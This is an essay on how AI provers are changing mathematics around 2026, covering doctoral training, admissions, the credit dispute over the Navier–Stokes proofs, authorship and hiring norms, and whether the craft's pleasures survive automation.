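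This scheme has two weaknesses. Koberda notes that finding a subtle error in an AI argument may take years of training, so a first-year student's checking may not help the leader much. And if the group's proofs are in Lean, students will have little step-by-step checking left to do. The scheme would work best for students who have already spent a long time working on problems without AI.

Etingof and Gerovitch also suggest that a thesis need not contain the first proof of anything, because its originality could lie in questions, connections or a synthesis of existing work. Of all the proposals, this would do the most to train people to pose questions, because a student who has to defend a choice of question for an hour would learn more about choosing than one who is given a problem in the first week.

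### Rules on AI in doctoral work

By late 2026 mathematicians had written a lot of advice on doctoral training. In September, Harvard CMSA's *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI* (2026) brought together 24 mathematicians, including Wood, Litt and Vakil. They offered their recommendations as a starting point for each department's discussions.

In October a group of symplectic geometers published *Recommendations on the use of AI for PhD students and supervisors* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). They allow AI as a tool but call it "never acceptable" to let a machine decide which questions matter or whether a result is interesting. They also concede that their guidelines may soon be obsolete. The guidelines don't bind universities, and the rules for a student still depend on the department and the supervisor.

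The October summit also called on universities and funding agencies to prioritise training and funding for students and early-career mathematicians. That month the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians adapt to AI. A mathematics professor at Dartmouth College estimates that training a doctoral student there costs at least $500,000 over five years. By that estimate, the full $15 million would pay for about 30 doctorates.

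### Admissions in 2026

In November Dartmouth announced it would admit no new doctoral students in mathematics for 2027–28. The programme normally takes seven to nine a year. 封面新闻's *“感到震惊”，顶尖名校宣布暂停数学博士招生* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the college will not read the applications it has already received. Current students keep their funding. The official reason is a review of the department. Its chair does not expect the college to reverse the decision.

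The evidence that AI is to blame is mixed. The anonymous Dartmouth professor who gave the cost estimate first mentioned falling federal support for theoretical research and the administration's new priorities. The professor also said that AI challenges a model of training in which students pose problems and prove theorems independently. D'Agostino (2026) adds in *It Is a Small Math Program* that Dartmouth is trying to cut $50 million from its spending. D'Agostino, who earned a doctorate there, thinks AI makes such programmes more necessary.

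George Washington University paused admissions to five doctoral programmes, including mathematics, for 2026–27 because of financial pressure. It plans to offer fully funded places in mathematics again for autumn 2027.

Broader figures also show a decline, but they cover every subject. In a survey by the Association of American Universities, 55 research universities admitted 15% fewer doctoral students for autumn 2026 than a year earlier. According to a post on a conservative blog, *Ph.D. Admissions Down 15% Over Past Year Amid Drop in International Applications* (LaChance, 2026), applications from American students rose by 3% while those from international students fell by 21%. If AI were putting people off doctorates in general, applications from Americans would probably have fallen too.

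These students also applied before most of the year's AI results in mathematics, so the figures provide almost no evidence of how students reacted to those results.

### What students say

Reports of students' reactions are so far anecdotal and come mostly from people who teach at well-known universities. The day after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, a student came to Ranade's office to talk about it and said, "I really need some therapy." Another told Ranade there seemed to be no point in making an effort now that models could do everything with a prompt. Many undergraduates in Ranade's laboratory used to apply for doctorates, but many now prefer to go straight into industry.

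Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes a talk at Berkeley two days after the announcement. Ken Ono, a mathematician who had left academia for the AI company Axiom Math, told about 150 students, postdocs and professors that they might be "graduating into a profession that might not even exist". The audience was angry and asked so many questions that Ono couldn't get through a slide without interruption.

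Kontorovich reports that doctoral students hear from social media, their peers and some famous professors that they should leave now, while they can. Other students are asking how training should change. Panidapu, in *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, wonders how to reconcile the new possibilities of personal tutoring with how easy it has become to cheat.

People deciding this winter whether to apply for doctorates have already seen the results of September and November. The number who start in autumn 2027 will be the first real measure of how far the discouragement has spread, though budget cuts will also affect that number.

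## Credit, authorship and careers

Koberda worries that a thesis no longer proves its author's ability, and the same worry applies to every paper a mathematician publishes. New PhDs compete for jobs with a list of publications, and a hiring committee can no longer tell from the list what the applicant did.

### What a name on a paper is for

Credit in science serves three purposes:

- *Reward.* Whoever publishes a result first gets the recognition. The sociologist Robert Merton pointed out that scientists give their discoveries away by publishing them, and recognition is nearly all they keep in return.
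- *Responsibility.* Authors vouch for the result, so readers know whom to ask when a step looks wrong.
- *Evidence of ability.* A hiring committee assumes that somebody who has proved a hard theorem can probably prove another.

Suppose Lena, a young mathematician, spends two years proving a theorem. She earns the recognition, she can defend every line because she wrote it, and a committee has good reason to hire her. Now suppose a language model gives her the same proof in an afternoon. She may still publish first, but she is recognized for asking a machine before anyone else did. She may be unable to defend parts of the proof, and the committee learns mostly that she had access to a good model.

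Results can also lose their novelty overnight. *On a potential type II singular model of the Navier Stokes equations* (2026), a paper about how the equations might break down, appeared on 19 November. The next day Alpöge and Buckmaster announced that the equations do break down without an outside force, and the paper needed an extra section to acknowledge this.

Responsibility suffers less visibly. Zheng and colleagues point out that whoever controls which evidence a person sees can shape a decision without the authority to make it. An agent that summarises its own 200-page proof for Lena has this influence over what she signs.

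### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Buckmaster and Alpöge's year of work on the approach that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had opened was a private project, which neither of their employers officially backed. They used OpenAI's Codex as well as Claude. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) and OpenAI's own statement give these dates:

- *15 August.* The pair obtain their result on the Euler equations with a smooth force. Lean verifies it a week later.
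- *1 September.* OpenAI's staff hear rumours that two Millennium problems have fallen and launch their agents.
- *3 September.* Buckmaster contacts a mathematician at OpenAI after hearing that information about the pair's progress has reached the company.
- *5 September.* OpenAI's agents finish their Navier–Stokes proof.
- *6 September.* Buckmaster speaks with OpenAI researchers, including Sébastien Bubeck.
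- *8 September.* OpenAI publishes its proof.

The pair held their Euler result back because the machine's argument was nearly unreadable and they wanted to publish one that people could follow. Tao and Cohn want mathematicians to take this kind of trouble. But the delay gave a better-equipped competitor two weeks to overtake them, so a rule that rewards whoever is first can punish people for taking time to understand a result before they announce it.

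OpenAI says it realised only later that the rumour concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge. It says its own result on Euler without a force led it to concentrate on Navier–Stokes, and that neither its researchers nor the agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. It recognises the pair's priority on Euler with a force. But Buckmaster says the pair put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. OpenAI says nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem, though it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. It considers this unlikely and says the two sets of proofs differ significantly.

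Lean can't resolve this dispute, because formal verification "cannot, by itself, settle scientific credit", as the mathematician Olga Holtz puts it in Torres (2026), *No. 025*, an issue of a newsletter about AI in science. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, the question depends on which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on that data, and what the agents' logs contain. Torres also relays a similar complaint from the mathematicians Andreas Thom and Gábor Kun, who believe that OpenAI's model drew on their ChatGPT conversations when it settled a problem in algebra. That report is third-hand, and there is no public evidence to settle it.

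Juhász, who does not excuse OpenAI's alleged conduct, says in Proofs and Prompts that scooping is much more common in mathematics than the community admits. People also forget a conversation and later rediscover its idea "independently", which Juhász compares to a language model with the conversation in its training data. The comparison fairly describes how borrowing can happen without intent. But a person can apologise when a colleague points out the borrowing, while it is hard to find out whether a model has borrowed an idea at all.

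The two sides also disagree about what OpenAI offered, and nobody independent has tested either account. Buckmaster says Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship, and asked why Buckmaster would ruin his career by going public. TNW reports that Bubeck has apologised for the career remark and says he never asked to remove Alpöge from the pair's own work. Bubeck says they were discussing making Buckmaster lead author of a rewritten version of OpenAI's proof, and he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to author OpenAI's work. His first message to Alpöge had promised the pair "all the academic accolades". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says the company offered to let them publish first and to suggest them for the prize.

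Even by OpenAI's account, the company offered the mathematician Buckmaster lead authorship of a proof he had not found. He declined. Had he accepted, he would have been very well placed to explain the proof, and readers would have credited him with discovering it. Bubeck says OpenAI's team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and couldn't contribute meaningfully to the mathematics.

Buckmaster's complaint about the prompts, as TNW describes it, is nearly the opposite of the single-prompt allegation that Scientific American reported. Bubeck had told the pair that the proof took "very little human input", which Buckmaster says turned out to be untrue.

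Riehl (2026), a mathematician, compared archived copies of OpenAI's paper and found that the first version did not cite Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, who perhaps have the strongest claim to the underlying idea. OpenAI replaced that version on the day of the announcement with one a page longer. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on recent Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) credits Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng with suggesting a closely related strategy.

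On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster posted two more results, both with Lean code. With Matei Coiculescu they gave a proof that the Euler equations can break down without a force, and on their own they gave one for Navier–Stokes. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, calls the Euler proof readable. He says the Navier–Stokes strategy is broadly clear, but that the paper still needs work to become a proper, professionally written proof. Both sides can now claim something:

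| | With a smooth force | Without a force |
|---|---|---|
| Euler | Buckmaster and Alpöge, August | OpenAI's agents, September; readable proof by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, November |
| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI's agents, September | Alpöge and Buckmaster, with Claude, November |

### What the Clay Institute has said about the prize

OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the $1 million. That matters less than it sounds, because the institute doesn't accept submissions and decides for itself which solutions to consider. Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), which date from 2018, set four conditions:

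1. A refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute has published the solution, although the institute can relax this requirement.
2. At least two years have passed since then.
3. Mathematicians around the world generally accept the solution.
4. It answers the questions in the official description.

A proof published in a journal in early 2027 could therefore not win before early 2029. The fourth condition is probably not an obstacle for OpenAI's proof, because the official description includes the version with a force.

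The institute also has options besides choosing between the two teams in the public argument. It pays special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on earlier published insights, and it can include the people who had those insights in the award, which could benefit Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. If the institute can't settle who deserves the credit, it can give no prize.

In September the Clay Mathematics Institute wrote that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its process was deliberately unhurried. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December after the Riemann proof, acknowledges that the rules predate today's formal verification. The institute stands by the principles behind them, which are correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". A proof that has been verified in Lean but that nobody understands meets only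 the first. The mathematicians who spend years explaining Alpöge's proof may therefore make it possible for the institute to award the prize to somebody else.

### Who may sign a paper

In January 2023, Nature and Science announced that they would not accept a language model as an author. Nature's reason was that authors are accountable for their work, and a model can't be.

Mathematicians adopted a similar principle in the Leiden Declaration, which they published in June 2026 after a workshop in the Dutch city the year before. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. Tao quotes four of its 23 recommendations:

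- *Human authorship.* "Credit and responsibility continue to belong to humans within the mathematical community".
- *Disclosure.* Authors should list the tools and computing resources they used, and referees who use AI should also be open about it.
- *Attribution.* Because automated tools attribute ideas poorly, authors should make an active effort to find the sources behind a result. When they can't trace them satisfactorily, they should admit it in the paper.
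- *Reviewing.* Authors should make papers easier to check, with precise references and, where feasible, formal proofs.

These are recommendations, so a company that publishes on its own website can ignore them. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper lists the company as its author, so readers have no particular person to ask about it. If the proof goes to a journal, as the Clay rules require, the editors will probably want people listed as its authors.

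A signature is easy to give, though, and Tao proposes a stricter test. He says authors should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with correct mathematics and proper attribution. He would treat a proof that no person can explain as incomplete, even if Lean has accepted it.

The talk test would repair much of the damage automation does to authorship. Lena would have to study her proof until she understood it, so her name on it would again mean that somebody can answer questions about it. The test doesn't establish who found the proof, and Buckmaster could have passed it on OpenAI's work. The test would also have kept the Riemann proof out of the journals for now. Publication can wait, but mathematicians need to know that the theorem is true so they can stop looking for a proof. Tao lists a public registry of formal proofs that could record such results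 in the meantime.

Tao's rule would be too strict in medicine if "explain" meant saying why a treatment works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain. A talk on a drug trial could reasonably cover how the researchers ran it and what could have gone wrong.

### Who counts as an inventor

Patent law uses a different standard for inventors than journals use for authors. In the United States, an inventor is a person who conceives the invention, meaning they form a definite and lasting idea of the complete, working thing. Building or testing it afterwards doesn't make someone an inventor. In 2022, a federal appeals court ruled that an inventor has to be a human being, after the computer scientist Stephen Thaler named an AI system as the inventor in two patent applications.

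In November 2025 the US Patent and Trademark Office replaced its earlier guidance on AI. It told examiners to treat AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment, and to apply the ordinary test of conception to the people who used them.

Suppose a chemist asks a model for a molecule that blocks a certain enzyme. The model proposes one, and the chemist makes it and confirms that it works. The chemist posed the question and checked the answer, but courts don't count a general goal as conception, and the idea of this particular molecule came from the model. That makes it hard to name a human inventor, and a patent isn't valid without one. A chemist who had redesigned half the molecule would have a much better claim to be the inventor.

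This rule fits the claim that scientists pose questions and check answers worse than any other existing rule does, because it rewards the work in between. It also gives the chemist a motive to understate how much the model contributed.

### Subtracting what AI can do

Several mathematicians want to change how colleagues judge one another. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) proposes judging a paper by what remains after subtracting everything that standard AI tools could have reproduced, including steps that a person carried out by hand. What remains might be the choice of problem, a decisive observation, a new concept, the organisation of a theory or the willingness to take responsibility for the mathematics.

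That sounds harsh, but it removes the incentive to hide AI use. Tao thinks the worst outcome would be for authors to use AI secretly to avoid criticism. If committees subtracted only the AI work that authors admitted to, authors would benefit from hiding it. Guo doesn't believe anyone can reliably detect hidden use from a paper's style, so the same deduction applies to every paper.

The subtraction is hard to carry out. A committee could test whether a model solves the problem, but posing the problem may itself be the contribution. The published solution may also be in the model's training data. "Standard" tools exclude the strongest ones. Only people with access to an internal Anthropic model could have produced the Riemann proof as Alpöge did. A committee that subtracted only what a subscription can reproduce would credit him with much of that model's work. The European Mathematical Society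 calls unequal access to such models a major problem for open science.

### Judging the person instead of the paper

Etingof and Gerovitch would put less weight on papers and more on the mathematicians themselves. They expect mathematics to move away from an "ownership culture", in which careers depend on being first and on a publication record. Departments would look for deep understanding, judgment, vision and the ability to communicate, and would rely more on talks, discussion and oral exams when hiring.

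An invented example shows how this differs from Guo's rule. Ines notices that a question about traffic networks can be restated as one about polynomials. A model proves the restated theorem in an afternoon and translates the 90-page proof into Lean. Ines reads only the introduction, while Omar spends four months cutting the proof to 15 pages and can explain at a blackboard what each step is for.

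| Part of the paper | Guo's subtraction | Hiring by talk and discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Ines restates the question | Full credit | Counts if Ines can discuss why it matters |
| The model finds the proof and writes the Lean code | Nothing | Nothing |
| Omar shortens and explains the proof | Only what a standard model couldn't have done | The main evidence in Omar's favour |

Guo's rule puts Ines ahead. Guo values simplifications and explanations, but also lists rearranging and expanding a proof among the things AI does well, so the rule could leave much of Omar's work uncredited. Omar would probably do better in an interview, because Ines would soon get stuck on follow-up questions about the proof. If next year's models can shorten proofs as well as Omar, Guo's rule would give Omar no credit for the same four months of work, even though Omar would understand the theorem just as well.

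Each scheme suits a different decision. A prize for the paper should reward what was hard to get, and Guo's rule does that reasonably well. A department hiring Omar should care more about what he understands, because he will spend the next 30 years teaching, refereeing and explaining things to colleagues. It would also want people like Ines, whom an interview focused on proofs could miss.

If 300 people apply for a job and three professors spend two hours interviewing each one, the interviews take 1,800 hours of professors' time. Publication records have been a quick way to draw up a shortlist, and Etingof and Gerovitch's proposal needs a replacement for them at that stage. Koberda's warning that oral assessment favours confident people and native speakers applies to job interviews too.

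The ownership culture has also helped outsiders. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer in his fifties at the University of New Hampshire, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other. Few departments would have invited him to speak before the proof, which made him famous within weeks. If an unknown lecturer published a proof of the same quality today, readers might only ask which AI model wrote it.

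### Paying for refereeing and exposition

The mathematician David Bessis calls the present system a "theorem economy" and has announced its fall. Tao cites the phrase when he argues that mathematicians should give less weight to being the first to solve a problem and more to exposition, refereeing and publication. Referees are now volunteers who get little credit, and their colleagues consider refereeing less prestigious than proving theorems.

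Under this proposal, Omar would have something to list on an application besides shared credit for a theorem. Tao points to *Mathematical Discourse*, a peer-reviewed journal that publishes videos of research talks, as one new kind of venue. Refereeing is harder to reward because it is usually anonymous, though editors could confirm who did it and how well.

Counting referee reports would fail, as counting theorems does, because a model can write both. Video talks are a little more reliable, because an audience can ask questions. The most reliable evidence seems to be what a person does in front of others who know the subject, but gathering it brings back the burden of interviews.

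### The case for crediting machines

The rule that only people get credit makes the record of who did what less accurate. The mathematicians who added the extra section to their November paper wrote that Claude "was able to prove" the breakdown of the Navier–Stokes equations under Alpöge and Buckmaster's guidance. The same day, Tao wrote that Alpöge and Buckmaster had generated the proof with heavy use of AI. A reader who wants to know what mathematicians can still do alone, or what to expect from the next model, needs to know how the work was divided.

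Juhász wants mathematics to enlarge public knowledge, whether people, AI or both make the discoveries. He asks what the public would think of cancer researchers who turned down a quick cure from AI because they valued the search. If the discovery is what matters, there is little reason to hide a machine's part in it. Naming the machine would also protect people, since Omar's four months are easier to see when the paper credits the model with finding the proof.

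The objections to crediting AI are strongest where credit means reward or responsibility. A model has no career to advance, and it can't be held responsible for a mistake ten years later. Crediting Claude also advertises Anthropic, and it can hide the contribution of the mathematicians whose papers the model learned from. The Leiden Declaration likewise states that AI "may obscure, but does not replace" the human labour behind a result.

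Many science journals already print a statement of which author designed the study, ran the experiments or wrote the text. A paper could list a model's work there while only people sign as authors. Guo would describe what the tools did, such as searching for counterexamples or repairing a proof, but normally leave out the product's name so that papers don't become advertisements. In their survey, Jiang, Liang and colleagues ask for the exact model, which anyone repeating the work would need, but Guo would keep that in a separate record.

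## Whether the change is a loss for those who do the work

A fair record of who did what gives researchers credit for their part in a paper, but it doesn't make that work worthwhile. A job can improve when it loses some of its parts, as cooking did for most cooks when they no longer had to pluck chickens. People who say AI will "reduce" scientists to asking questions and checking answers usually assume the remaining job will be worse, but that doesn't follow.

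### Earlier divisions of labour

Some scientists already work much as the two-role claim describes. The head of a large biology laboratory picks projects, applies for grants, questions students about their results and may go years without running an experiment. Heads give up the bench, which some of them miss, in return for rank, pay and a share of the credit for what the laboratory publishes. But they spent years doing experiments first, so they have enjoyed that work and learned to judge it. Somebody who only ever asked questions and checked results would have missed both. A student who takes over the experiments can also still enjoy making one work, whereas nobody gets that enjoyment when a machine does them.

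The French engineer Gaspard de Prony divided work more sharply in 1791, when he began calculating about 200,000 logarithms to at least 14 decimal places. He had read Adam Smith on the pin factory and wanted to make logarithms the same way. According to the historian Daston, in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, a few distinguished mathematicians developed the formulas, and seven or eight people trained in algebra turned these into simple steps. Another 70 or 80 workers, who knew only elementary arithmetic, did the sums in duplicate to catch errors, so the mathematicians probably had little checking to do.

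It is hard to see who lost from Prony's division of labour. The mathematicians avoided work that an astronomer had called "labour harder than thrashing", and the workers had paid jobs. Calculation lost standing, because Prony noticed that the least intelligent workers made the fewest mistakes, and Charles Babbage concluded that a machine could replace them. The comparison with AI fails because Prony's mathematicians still did the mathematics of developing the formulas. Under the strong form of the two-role claim, they would have handed that over too.

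The people who calculated for observatories, insurers and railways over the next century and a half were called "computers", and some of them clearly did lose. William Dunkin, a former miner, calculated tables for the British Nautical Almanac at home in Cornwall. When the almanac moved the work to a London office in 1831, he moved with it, and he regretted the loss of his home and independence for the rest of his life. The almanac did not bring in machines until around 1930, when its superintendent, Leslie Comrie, wanted cheaper staff in place of "the old-time highly-paid computers" and hired unmarried women to run the machines. One man used to produce the table of the Moon's transits alone in four or five months, but now six or seven people shared the job, following at least 100 sets of instructions. The new methods were at least 20% cheaper.

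The women gained jobs, but the work was exhausting. Operators had to concentrate without a break to avoid errors, although inventors had promised to relieve people of mental effort. Even a French railway manager devoted to efficiency thought that nobody could punch cards for more than six and a half hours a day, or more than 14 days in a row. Checking what AI produces could become exhausting in the same way.

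Electronic computers eventually ended the occupation of calculating by hand, and mathematics went on growing. The mathematician Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *The future of the human mathematician*, points out that Gauss made tables of primes by hand, while a computer can now list primes into the trillions in minutes. This precedent is reassuring for anyone who sees finding proofs as a chore, as astronomers had seen calculation for centuries, but many mathematicians love finding proofs. The few people whose special talent was calculation also suffered. In the 18th century a child who was quick at sums might have passed for a future genius, but by the late 19th century such people were performing in vaudeville. A mathematician whose gift is solving hard problems that other people pose is in a similar position now.

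### Goods inside and outside a craft

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave a useful way to describe these losses in *After Virtue* (1981). He imagines teaching chess to a child who would rather have sweets, by giving the child some sweets for playing and more for winning, so the child has every reason to cheat. With time, the child may come to enjoy what chess itself offers, such as a particular kind of analysis and imagination, and then cheating would defeat the purpose of playing.

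The sweets are an *external* good, as are money, rank and fame, because people can get them in other ways. People can get an *internal* good only by taking part in the activity or one very like it, and only those who have taken part can judge its worth. A craft, in this sense, is work that has internal goods.

Mathematicians have made much the same distinction. Kahn thinks they all agree only that their subject is fun and that it earns them friends and a living. In *On the impact of AI on the mathematical practice*, Rivera (2026) separates mathematics as a vocation from mathematics as a profession, with its publications, recognition and competition.

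A puzzle shows what the internal goods are. Cutting two opposite corners off a chessboard leaves 62 squares, which 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, cannot cover. Every domino covers one black and one white square, but opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and only 30 of the other.

Anyone who has read that paragraph knows the answer and understands it, but they have missed the half-hour of failed attempts and the moment of noticing the colours, and can no longer solve the problem for themselves. Understanding and solving are both internal goods, and a machine that explained its proofs perfectly would preserve understanding while taking away solving.

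### The case that the change destroys the pleasure

In September 2026, as Quanta Magazine reported, Aaronson wrote in his post *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that human mathematicians are "forevermore dethroned as the main theorem-proving entities on planet earth". That status is an external good, since somebody else can take it. He also says that he doesn't expect to prove a theorem again because anyone needs him to. If he does prove one, it will be for "enjoyment or edification", so by his account the enjoyment of the work remains.

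But being needed matters for reasons besides rank. Part of the satisfaction of proving a theorem is that nobody knew it before. Mathematicians who work on problems that machines have already settled can still enjoy solving them, as people enjoy the domino puzzle, but they lose the satisfaction of discovery.

Kahn describes the pleasures, such as staring into the distance with a stack of paper, filling a blackboard with a colleague, and even the slow satisfaction of proofreading. He wonders whether any of the fun will be left for mathematicians who use AI in their work, or for those who don't. In *Hostages*, Mordecki (2026) writes that mathematicians have already "handed over our most sacred belongings", including the joy of having the idea that solves a problem, and that they hardly noticed.

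Competition for jobs could push scientists to give AI the part of their work they like best. Suppose a project takes 1,000 hours, with 300 spent on ideas and 700 on routine work. Ana gives AI only the routine work, finishes three projects in the time one used to take, and enjoys nearly every hour. Ben gives AI everything and finishes a project in a day. If universities hire whoever publishes most, Ben gets the job. Ana is still free to work out the ideas herself, but she has to choose between that internal good and the external good of a job.

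Some of the loss falls on people who never use AI. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, the mathematician Matt Baker quotes a colleague, Josephine Yu, who marvels at the human minds behind the papers she reads and feels part of a conversation that goes back thousands of years. She wouldn't buy an album of AI-generated songs by her favourite band, and she compares a machine's theorem to such an album. If most new papers came from machines, Yu would lose that conversation even if she never used AI herself.

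The jobs that remain may also be poor compensation. Weinreich (2026), in *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics*, says that checking a flood of AI papers sounds boring rather than prestigious. He compares a mathematician who passes on a machine's proof and the machine's explanation of it to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The novice is sure of one win or two draws just by relaying their moves. The comparison is fair to somebody who can't follow the mathematics or choose what to simplify, but it is unfair to Tao, whose explanation of the Jacobian counterexample Weinreich has in mind, because Tao did both.

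### The case that it frees people

In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Avigad (2026) hopes that mathematicians will use AI to do "the kind of mathematics we know and love, but better". Avigad, who directs an American institute that promotes such tools, asks whether it would be so bad if AI helped settle the great open problems, and urges mathematicians to take charge of the technology instead of fighting it.

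His own example shows how hard it can be to keep the enjoyable part. In 2024 the student Sidharth Hariharan and Viazovska began translating her proof about packing spheres in eight dimensions into Lean. Volunteers joined, and the team was happy to accept code written by AI. Then, early in 2026, the company Math Inc. secretly finished the formal proof with its own AI agent, which one observer called "drive-by proving".

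The finished proof mattered little in itself, since nobody doubted the theorem. The team wanted to understand the argument better and to build a library that others could use. Math Inc. has since given the team credit and promised to help clean up the code, and Avigad is cautiously optimistic about the outcome. The team welcomed AI while its members controlled how it was used, but AI spoiled the project, at least for a while, when someone else took that control.

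Baker calls AI "a fantastic tool" at this stage of his career. He has used it to prove new theorems and write software, and above all to understand mathematics that interests him. This is a large gain for someone curious about many subjects, because learning enough of an unfamiliar one to work in it used to take years. Such a person may get more internal goods from solving ten problems with a machine doing half the work than from solving one alone.

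Dana Moshkovitz had worked for many years on the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to certain problems, when an OpenAI model proved it in October. That night she complained to her husband, Aaronson, that the paper was almost unreadable. She also said that mathematics might become "heavenly" for people with vision and creative ideas that AI could help to check and carry out. Aaronson (2026) published her messages on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*.

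Her forecast is close to the strong form of the two-role claim, and she presents it as good news. It is, for people who most enjoy having visions, but someone like Tsimerman, who most loves solving a hard problem and being first, would get much less out of it. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, is "more thrilled than scared" for now, and compares himself to a swimmer lifted by a huge wave who can't tell what will happen when it breaks.

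All of these optimists already have established careers. They learned to solve problems before AI could, and most of them don't need to find a job.

### What early-career mathematicians report

Three graduate students at MIT collected the best evidence so far on people who do need one. They planned a small questionnaire for their own department, but it spread to nearly 60 universities and brought in 268 anonymous replies from graduate students and postdocs in mathematics. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives these results:

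- Nearly 70% said they had become less inclined to stay in academic mathematics.
- More than half of those who used AI in their research disliked using it.
- More than 60% paid for a subscription themselves.
- About 17%, or roughly 45 people, spent $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT.

DeepTech attributes the spending to fear of falling behind in the race to publish. If that is right, many of the people spending are in Ana's position and have decided to work like Ben.

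The 70% figure is less dramatic than the report's headline that 70% of graduate students are thinking of quitting. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, quotes a question, apparently from this survey, about whether "the probability of you continuing in academic math" had changed. A student who went from 90% sure of continuing to 80% sure would count as less likely to stay.

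News reports also disagree about another number. DeepTech says that more than three quarters had gradually lost their drive to do research because AI was moving so fast. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) says that 76.3% expected more difficulty in getting an academic post. These may be answers to two different questions, or one report may have mislabelled the figure. The difference matters because lost drive suggests that the internal goods are disappearing, while fear about jobs concerns external ones.

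People worried about AI were probably more likely to pass the questionnaire on and to fill it in, so the 268 replies can't show how common these feelings are. The students ran the survey once, so they can't tell whether morale was better in 2025, and they ran it before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Budget cuts have also made academic jobs harder to get. What people say about leaving is a rough guide to whether they leave.

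The other evidence is even weaker. In October, Mark Hagen of the University of Bristol invited researchers to answer six or 14 open questions about AI and their own circumstances. Hagen (2026) says in *Informal questionnaire for researchers* that it isn't meant as a rigorous survey. The best-known figure on laboratory scientists' job satisfaction comes from Toner-Rodgers's paper, whose data MIT has disowned. So there is some evidence that many young mathematicians are unhappy, but little here about anyone else.

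### Declining to use AI

Some mathematicians have decided not to take part. Weinreich suggests that they might call themselves "AI vegetarians" or "AI vegans", and leaves it to the profession to define the terms. Kahn's four levels of use are a good start:

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Typesetting, transcription, spelling | All the mathematics |
| 1 | Literature searches, finding mistakes, translation into Lean | All the proving and writing |
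| 2 | Enough of the mathematics to count as a co-author, if it were human | A share of the proving |
| 3 | Proves the theorem and writes the paper | Very little |

Kahn says each mathematician has to decide which level to work at, and the profession has to decide which levels to reward. The first decision mostly concerns internal goods and the second external ones. Weinreich wants the profession to favour people who abstain from AI, with departments reserving some posts for them and giving more weight to AI-free papers in promotions. About 150 mathematicians wrote to him after he circulated his essay, and in September they formed the Association for Human Mathematics, which soon had about 700 members.

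The association condemned OpenAI's October release of AI-written mathematics, writing, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that people widely mocked this, and he imagines G. H. Hardy asking the self-taught Ramanujan who had told him to prove all those identities. The sentence deserves the mockery as an objection to new theorems, but it makes more sense as a complaint from people who were enjoying the problems.

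Abstaining from AI protects the pleasure of solving a problem, but not the value of the result to others. Before releasing a finished paper, Ronnie Cheng gave the same problem to an AI system called Danus, which found an equivalent proof without having seen Cheng's work. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) asks whether writing AI-vegan papers is a good use of money and effort if AI does some of the work better and even helps people understand. It concludes that human traditions are still worth sustaining, partly so that one generation can pass on its knowledge to the next.

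Liu argues that the profession should respect and protect mathematicians who prefer to rely on their own creativity, because nobody can be sure that they won't be needed. This is a better argument for reserving posts for them than that they enjoy the work, and it appeals even to people who like AI. Etingof and Gerovitch also want respect for people who abstain from using AI, though they warn that the profession as a whole has "no button to opt out".

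### Chess, medicine and day jobs

Chess is the usual example of a craft that survived after machines became better at it. Computers have been the best players for 20 years, but people still play, and the standard of human play has risen. Kahn attributes this to rules that exclude machines and an audience that wants to watch people. He contrasts chess with medicine, where a patient with advanced lung cancer would not refuse a cure because AI had helped to find it.

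People who do mathematics value it much as players value chess, but many others need its results, as patients need medicine. Borretti argues in *Mathematics Without Mathematicians* that chess survived computers because it is self-contained. Chess results can't be used to predict how planets move or how a drug binds to a protein, so there is little demand for games between two computers. Customers will want a machine that does mathematics better and more cheaply than people because it is useful.

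This is a strong objection to the idea that mathematicians will keep their jobs the way chess players have, but it doesn't show that people will stop doing mathematics for pleasure. Avigad separates jobs from pleasure when he calls the chess comparison "small comfort". Schools don't make children play chess for 13 years, and few people can earn a living by teaching it. Music and art, which he thinks are closer to mathematics, also struggle for money.

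Amateurs could still enjoy the smaller pleasures, as solvers of chess problems and crosswords do. Research is harder to fit around a day job. A problem that takes a doctoral student 2,000 hours would take someone with five free hours a week nearly eight years. Enayat says that first-rate work in pure mathematics has usually depended on long uninterrupted periods of study. MacIntyre thought that no practice lasts long without institutions to support it, and that institutions necessarily deal in money and status. If he is right, mathematicians who lost their salaries would in time lose many of the internal goods too.

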